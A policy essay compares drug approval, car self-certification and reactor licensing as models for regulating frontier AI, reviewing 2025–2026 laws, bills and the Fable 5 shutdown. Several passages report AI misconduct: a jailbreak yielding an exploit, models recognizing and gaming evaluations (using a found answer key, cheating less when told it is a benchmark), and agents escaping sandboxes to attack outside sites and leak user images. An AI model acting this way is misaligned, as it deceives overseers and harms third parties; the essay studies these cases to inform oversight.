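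People also notice harm from a drug more than harm from the lack of one. The parents of a child harmed by thalidomide knew what had happened and could testify in Congress. The family of someone who died of a heart attack in 1975 could not know that a beta blocker would have helped. Alexander Schmidt, then FDA's commissioner, complained in 1974 that congressional committees had never investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. The pressure on the agency can change when patients know what they are missing. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and that month the agency announced quicker procedures for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases.

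Some benefits of approval are just as hard to see. When a company abandons a dangerous drug because it expects the FDA to reject it, nobody can identify the patients the drug would have harmed.

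## Which regime do current AI rules and bills resemble?

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose models to get licenses from an independent oversight body. A later bill in Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. None of these proposals became law, and the laws that did pass let developers decide whether to release a model.

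### Laws in Europe and the states

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does so. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

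The Commission can make a developer restrict or recall a frontier model, but it does not approve models before release. This is closer to American self-certification of cars than to the European system, in which governments approve a car's brakes in advance.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would fall under the extra European duties but not the Californian ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules, notes that disagreements over scope can seem small but have often held up legislation.

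Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Carmakers certify that their brakes meet a limit NHTSA wrote, but AI developers in California write their own frameworks. The state can punish a developer for breaking its promises, so a developer can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less.

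New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard much like NHTSA's test for defects. The final law has no such ban. Illinois has a similar law, and DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that it is the only one of the three to require third-party audits.

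### The June 2 order

The Commerce Department's AI testing center tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a second voluntary route. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

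The order's section on these reviews does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer applies only to that section. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Two models offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners working on cyberdefense. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

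On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

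Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. The company says it will give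 the government early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and tell officials about significant ways around its safeguards.

The directive resembled a recall because it came three days after release, but it took effect immediately, whereas NHTSA must offer a public hearing before it can force a recall. Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while security teams in allied countries lost access.

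### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone but limited access at the government's request, a change Altman called "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government decided before the public release, as the FDA does for a drug, but the June 2 order did not require OpenAI to wait for that decision.

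Officials completed the voluntary framework by its early August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The officials went through it with selected companies on August 4 but did not publish it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Various officials, rather than a single agency, review each model. The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets a reported limit on employees' access to mean that the developer's own staff could not freely use the model during the review. If so, the limit would be one of the few controls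 on internal deployment. Models with public weights are exempt, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington.

In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) found that people in the industry still did not know who would review their models or how to start a review. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

### Licensing without a statute?

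Adam Conner, who wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, calls the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer objects that it is arbitrary and burdensome.

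Lutnick's announcement of Fable 5's return supports the critics. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But the order does not require anyone to submit a model, and a developer that skips the review breaks no published rule. A company could test this by refusing a request and releasing its model anyway, but Anthropic and OpenAI both complied.

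In practice, the government has gained much of a licensing agency's leverage without accepting the same constraints. A drug company knows the legal standard and the date by which the FDA aims to decide, and it can appeal a refusal. Under the framework, even the threshold for coverage may be classified. Conner worries that an administration could hold back a disliked company's model while clearing a rival's. The Defense Department's legal fight with Anthropic, which began in February, gives this concern some basis, but it does not show that the June directive was retaliation.

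### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal regulation eight days apart. OpenAI's plan, which came first, would require evaluation by the Commerce Department's testing center, but Khan points out that the evaluator could not block a release. NHTSA's star ratings are similar. The agency has new cars crash-tested and publishes the results, but a carmaker may keep selling a car with one star. Khan adds that most of what OpenAI's plan depends on, such as definitions of the thresholds, does not exist yet.

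On June 10, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Quartz (2026) reported that under Anthropic's framework, developers would run tests and publish summaries, and at least one independent evaluator would review the findings. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

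Khan likens Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. But if the government may only stop models that fail, a model that passes needs no signed approval. The plan would then be closer to automatic clearance under the 1938 drug law than to the explicit approval drugs have needed since 1962.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it also covered topics such as workforce training and international standards. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

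The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on bigger companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

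*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would license evaluators rather than models. An evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry to get a license. It could lose the license if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give evaluators a reason to report bad results, which Industrial Bio-Test lacked.

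The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to the FDA's test for drugs but unlike the NRC's minimum standard, which must be met regardless of benefits.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days based on a preliminary finding, and for renewable periods of 90 days based on a full written finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the government would bear the burden of justifying the order, as it does with cars. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

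Emergency orders would also become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for this purpose, though perhaps they still could for other national security reasons.

The bill could weaken over time because the Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

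The bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors are targeting the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a different bill in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

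### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

In September Reuters reported that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the senators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

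Under that draft, the government could act first and the company would then have to sue, which favors the regulator. A draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, would reverse this. The government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

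The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators find a 5 percent chance that a model will help someone kill 2,000 people within three years. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the government might not be able to show that an attack was imminent. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same limit, although a licensed verifier could still prescribe corrective action.

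Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June directive supports this, since the Commerce Department did not have to go to court before acting. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. Even so, the draft is much weaker than Amodei's June proposal, which would require models to meet high safety standards.

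### Against the three regimes

The standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed follows a model from finance. American stockbrokers who deal with the public must generally belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, supervised by a federal agency, that writes rules and inspects and fines its members. Because membership is compulsory, a broker cannot escape a fine by resigning, but an AI company could if no law required it to belong to the standards body.

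| Rule or proposal | Who tests | Who decides on release | What the government can do | Closest regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | Developer | Fine the developer, or restrict or recall the model | Self-certification |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Fine the developer | Self-certification, to the developer's own framework |
| June order and August framework, on paper | Developer, and the government if invited | Developer | Review for up to 30 days | None, because it is voluntary |
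| Handling of GPT-5.6 | Developer and government | Government, in effect | Ask the developer to wait | Premarket approval without a statute |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Government | Developer | Test, but not block | Self-certification with government tests |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developer, with an outside evaluator | Developer, unless the model fails | Block or reverse a release | The 1938 drug law |
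| FRONTIER Act | Developer, with a licensed verifier for the largest firms | Developer | Suspend a model in an emergency | Self-certification with emergency powers |
| Senate draft | Undecided | Developer, unless the government objects | Block a release, subject to challenge in court | The 1938 drug law |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators | Developer | Block a model after persuading a court | Self-certification with a narrow recall power |
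| Industry standards body | Evaluators that the body might assign | Undecided | Undecided | Self-regulation |

No plan in the table uses staged licensing. The FRONTIER Act would let the government interrupt a model's development, but companies would not need permission to start training a model or to use it internally.

The bills now before Congress will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, have begun work on a separate bipartisan bill. They released an outline on November 19, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office.

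## Does frontier AI meet the conditions each regime needs?

The government had published no test for GPT-5.6 to pass when it asked OpenAI to hold the model back. Congress could give an agency the FDA's power to refuse approval and tell it to write such tests. But that power works for drugs partly because a molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, a known company makes it, and a trial can show what it does.

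Carpenter and Ezell asked in 2024 whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a minimum set of compulsory experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. This definition excludes systems in which an agency only collects test reports or grants licenses without looking at evidence.

Approval of this kind has five conditions. The regulator must be able to define what it is approving and identify the firms that have to apply. It needs tests that measure the risk. It has to see testing and development, so that firms cannot hide bad results or skip the process. It must also be able to enforce a refusal.

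Carpenter and Ezell concluded that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly. The difficulties they name include defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms, risks that can spread, and the division of work among many companies. The first two are the most serious, because nobody can write the test without a defined product and a list of harms. FDA reviewers don't know in advance whether a new molecule will damage the liver, but they know to check for it, while nobody has a comparable list of harms to check for in a general-purpose model.

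Self-certification works only if companies can check their own products against objective standards and regulators can correct harms after sale. Staged licensing requires a facility that is costly and hard to hide, and an analysis that predicts its behavior before anyone switches it on.

### One model, several makers

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for approving frontier models that borrows most of its procedure from aircraft certification. It argues that developers already work in stages that a regulator could use as approval gates. They design a model, train it at great expense, test it and then release it, much as Boeing designs, builds and tests an airliner.

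The comparison with drugs, cars and reactors works best when training ends and one company holds a single set of weights. It becomes weaker after release. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, trained R1 further so that it would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, and published the result under a new name. If R1 had needed approval, a regulator would have had to decide whether Perplexity's version was a new product and which company had to test it. A law could name Perplexity as the applicant, but Perplexity did not have DeepSeek's training data.

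The FDA can also judge a drug or a piece of medical software against its stated use. But customers use one frontier model to draft contracts, write code and run other programs, and no single trial covers all these uses.

### Few firms and large buildings

The leading developers are easy to identify. Khan counts about five, and *Certified Safe* predicts that the number will stay small because developing dangerous abilities requires large investments. Regulators could then exempt everyone else by setting a threshold for training computation.

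The largest computing clusters are also hard to hide. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial thermal images showing 33 gas turbines running at xAI's data center in Memphis, while the company was seeking a permit for 15. But an aerial image cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Smaller projects are much harder to find. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 3 megawatts, which many ordinary data centers can supply. To estimate the computation, engineers multiply six operations by the number of parameters active at once and by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data:

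6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is a third of the European Union's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little compute. Yet on several mathematics and coding tests, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models on sale.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges this weakness, noting that Mistral-7B, from late 2023, outperformed the best model of 2021 with one fortieth as many parameters. A threshold can cover the leading developers, since they usually use the most computation, but it will miss later models that reach the same ability with less.

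### Models that recognize tests

Tests can miss a harm because nobody thought to look for it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery.

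Models can also learn to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, asking which came from evaluations and which from ordinary use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. However, a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

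Some models clearly do consider whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which research benchmark it was working on, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has also found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations.

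The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also made the model more alert to being tested. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, covert actions increased, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the test.

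A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a larger effect in a newer model. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark cut the rate to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

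*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of those where it did not. But it found that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, but still carried out the hazardous task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research on open-weight models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

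A regulator therefore could not apply one correction to every score. It would have to measure the effect for each model and each kind of behavior. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the quantity it would need as

*D* = *p*(test) − *p*(use),

where *p* is the rate of some behavior under test-like and ordinary conditions. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests and the legal limit for real use is 10 percent, so it appears to pass. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, then *D* = −0.20 and the rate in real use is

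0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25,

well over the limit.

More tests of the same kind would not reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. Suppose one model refuses dangerous requests every time in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while another refuses half the time in both. Both would score 50 percent on a benchmark that mixes the two settings equally, however many times the regulator runs it. The regulator can tell the models apart only by comparing their results between the two settings.

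Developers do not yet publish that comparison consistently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a reviewer linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The report gives little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

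This weakens the grounds for approving a model more than the grounds for rejecting one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, so a regulator may reasonably refuse it. The regulator learns less from a model that never tries. Even a failed test can mislead the regulator about how often a model misbehaves, because the model may act recklessly if it treats the test as a simulation with no real consequences.

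### Standards without a number

A carmaker knows that its brakes must stop the car within 70 meters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one of the company's thresholds for biological weapons as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not reach this threshold.

The company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Graders estimated that the work teams had done with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model stays below the threshold but objects that nobody has said what number would cross it. He disputes a separate decision by Anthropic that its threshold for automated AI research had not been reached, even though METR, an outside evaluator, had estimated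 that AI was speeding up such research inside the company about 1.9 times and perhaps as much as 3 times.

Informed people can make good decisions this way, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic usually does. But self-certification requires more, because if a company and its regulator can reasonably disagree about what the 15 days mean, the regulator will struggle to prove that a certificate was false.

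Objective standards are more realistic for the systems around a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central control that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector could time that as easily as a braking test. A fast stop limits the damage from a dangerous model but doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

### Predicting a model before it runs

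Reactor engineers can calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pipe breaks, and check the answer against experiments. AI developers can predict some results of training. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also said that certain abilities remained hard to predict, and a licensing decision would depend on those abilities.

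OpenAI now wants developers to prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Risk assessments can also change quickly. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about what models had done during cybersecurity evaluations.

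Early reactors did not fully meet this condition either. The AEC let a company build Fermi 1 with important safety questions unanswered, and part of its fuel melted in 1966. The radiation stayed inside the plant. Engineers could not predict every failure, but they could surround the reactor with barriers designed for a severe one. A poorly understood technology can therefore be licensed if the barriers around it are reliable, but the barriers around AI have failed.

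### Harm before release

OpenAI trains and tests unreleased models in sandboxes, digital environments that are supposed to keep them off the open internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026, and that hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company later disclosed dozens of other incidents. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users.

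OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. In August it announced tighter security and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy.

On September 20, about a month after that announcement, a research model in a search test found an unintended way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped its most capable models again, until October 1. On October 23, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer allow frontier models onto the internet during training.

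Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that models reached real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

If a regulator had waited for an application to sell these models, the harm would have occurred before it had anything to decide. Drugs rarely pose this problem, because an untested molecule in a locked laboratory can hurt very few people. Reactors rarely do either, because a half-built one usually has no fuel in it. But a half-trained AI model can already act, because in reinforcement learning the developer lets it attempt tasks and rewards it for succeeding. The September model's task was to find information, which was not itself forbidden.

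Requiring approval before release also gives the regulator less leverage over an AI developer than over a drug company. A drug earns almost nothing until FDA approves it, but a developer can use an unreleased model to write code and speed up its own research. METR's estimate suggests that this use is already very valuable. If a regulator delayed the release, the developer could keep using the model internally and train its successor.

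Public rules barely cover the development and internal use of frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the state some visibility, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and an agent can escape and be caught well within three months. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promises safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level, regardless of plans for release. But this is OpenAI's own policy, and its leaders decide whether to accept its safety advisers' recommendations.

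### Refusals and recalls

Inside the United States, the government can enforce a decision against a known company that runs its model on its own servers, as it did with Anthropic in June. When harms build up gradually across many conversations, such a model is easier to recall than a car because users don't have to take anything to a dealer.

Nobody can recall published weights in this way, and foreign models are also hard to keep out. A car built abroad has to pass through a port before anyone can drive it in the United States, whereas Americans could simply download R1. The government could forbid American companies to host or use an unapproved foreign model. Most companies would probably obey, but a criminal who wanted the model for a cyberattack would not.

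Theft could defeat a ban as well. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, a policy research organization, which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even large investments in security might not stop the most capable states from stealing models. The paper also warns that a firm could secretly use an unapproved model internally, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator tested.

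### Whether the gaps can be closed

*Certified Safe* addresses the problem of early harm by requiring companies to get permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. To get it, a company would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and show that its security worked. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. To improve compliance, the paper recommends better tracking of computing power and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

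If OpenAI had needed permission before training, an official would have had a reason to inspect its sandboxes in advance. The inspection might still have missed the gap, because OpenAI had just strengthened its controls when the September model got through. A permission requirement would also depend on the company's estimates of future abilities, which are the least reliable part of the evidence.

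Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit to address models' ability to recognize tests. Auditors would give a model the same tasks under test-like and ordinary conditions, measure the difference and limit their conclusions accordingly. For example, they might report that a model can do something without claiming to know how often it would. Li and colleagues' method could help by identifying tests that models easily recognize, so that evaluators can replace them. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a model could still adapt to their audit, and for some tasks nobody can build a realistic "ordinary" version.

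Carpenter and Ezell think lighter forms of regulation and better evaluations could gradually overcome some of the difficulties. The history of drug trials supports this view. But the FDA learned from products that usually harmed one user at a time, and it could correct its methods before the next application. If a single AI failure could kill thousands of people, waiting to learn from failures would be much more dangerous.

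Some of the missing conditions are easier to supply than others. Congress could pass an ordinary statute giving a regulator access to training records and internal tests, but legislation could not produce a test that models fail to recognize as a test, or a way to recall published weights.

| Regime | Condition | Status in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Identifiable unit | Partly met | Weights are identifiable when training ends, but others can modify published models |
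| Premarket approval | Identifiable firms | Met at the frontier | A handful of well-known companies lead, though cheaper models follow |
| Premarket approval | Tests that measure risk | Partly met | Tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot reliably show that a model is safe |
| Premarket approval | Visible testing and development | Unmet | Regulators depend mostly on voluntary access and companies' own summaries |
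| Premarket approval | Enforceable bans | Partly met | The government can stop a known American service, but not downloaded copies |
| Self-certification | Objective standards | Unmet for dangerous behavior | Thresholds rest on judgment, though some security measures have clear tests |
| Self-certification | Harms that can be corrected after sale | Partly met | Developers can withdraw hosted models, but not published weights or the effects of one catastrophic misuse |
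| Staged licensing | Visible, costly facility | Partly met | The largest clusters are conspicuous, but DeepSeek's was not |
| Staged licensing | Analysis that predicts behavior before operation | Unmet | Developers can forecast average performance better than dangerous abilities |

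## What would each regime require of one frontier model?

Suppose an American developer is ready to train a frontier model, Heron, with 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold. Training will take five months. The developer's staff will then use Heron for two months before the company sells access to it. Nobody knows yet that Heron will be unusually good at breaking into computers.

The table applies three designs to Heron. The review times are assumptions, since no law sets them. The twelve months under approval match the FDA's goal for a standard review of a new active ingredient.

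| | Approval | Self-certification | Staged licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Permission to train, then a certificate for use | Tests, a signed declaration, release | Separate licenses for training, staff use and release |
| Evidence | Forecasts before training, then an experiment for each requirement | Results on tests that the government has published | Proof of containment, then records from training and staff use |
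| Who tests | The developer, and the agency repeats a sample | The developer, and a government laboratory checks some models after release | The developer, with inspectors on site |
| Who decides | A board at the agency | The developer | The agency |
| Review time | 2 months before training, 12 after | None | 2 months before training, 1 before staff use, 2 before release |
| Staff start using Heron | Month 19 | Month 5 | Month 8 |
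| Public release | Month 19 | Month 7 | Month 12 |
| Remedy for a later hazard | Suspend or revoke the certificate | Order a recall | Withdraw one license or all of them |

### Approval, gate by gate

*Certified Safe* proposes a Federal AI Administration whose approval a developer would need before moving from one phase of development to the next. Heron exceeds the proposal's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a board of agency officials and independent experts would have to authorize its training before it began.

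The developer must forecast what Heron will be able to do at set points during training. Suppose the developer predicts that a half-trained Heron will solve 30 to 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and Heron solves 55 percent. The developer then has to revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can pause training if it would probably not have authorized a model this capable. The developer has a reason to forecast accurately, because a forecast that is too high makes it pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and one that is too low risks a pause.

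While Heron trains, the agency would draw up the requirements for its release, starting with general rules and adding special conditions for unusual features, as aviation officials did 32 times for the Airbus A380. After training, the developer would run the experiments. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat some of the experiments, without necessarily telling the developer which.

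If Heron fails the requirement on hacking, the developer can offer more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a narrower use, such as access for vetted security firms. The final certificate lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. The developer's own staff also need permission to use the model, so the table shows its engineers waiting until month 19.

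Approval has one great advantage over the other designs: doubt counts against release, which matters most for irreversible harms. But the board can only be as good as its list of requirements. *Certified Safe* classes writing a complete list as a "deep" challenge, its label for problems that need significant further work. Aviation officials can require that the expected number of casualties from a rocket launch stay below 1 in 10,000 because engineers can calculate that number, but nobody can calculate it for Heron. The board would have to refuse almost every capable model or approve some on an incomplete list, in which case customers might trust the certificate more than the evidence justified.

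### A signed declaration

Under self-certification, the government publishes its tests before Heron exists. One test might limit how often the model helps a user break into a practice network. Another might give the developer 60 seconds to stop the model's output. The developer runs the tests while its staff use Heron, publishes the results and has an executive sign a declaration that Heron passed. As with cars, the developer breaks the law if it had reason to know that the declaration was false.

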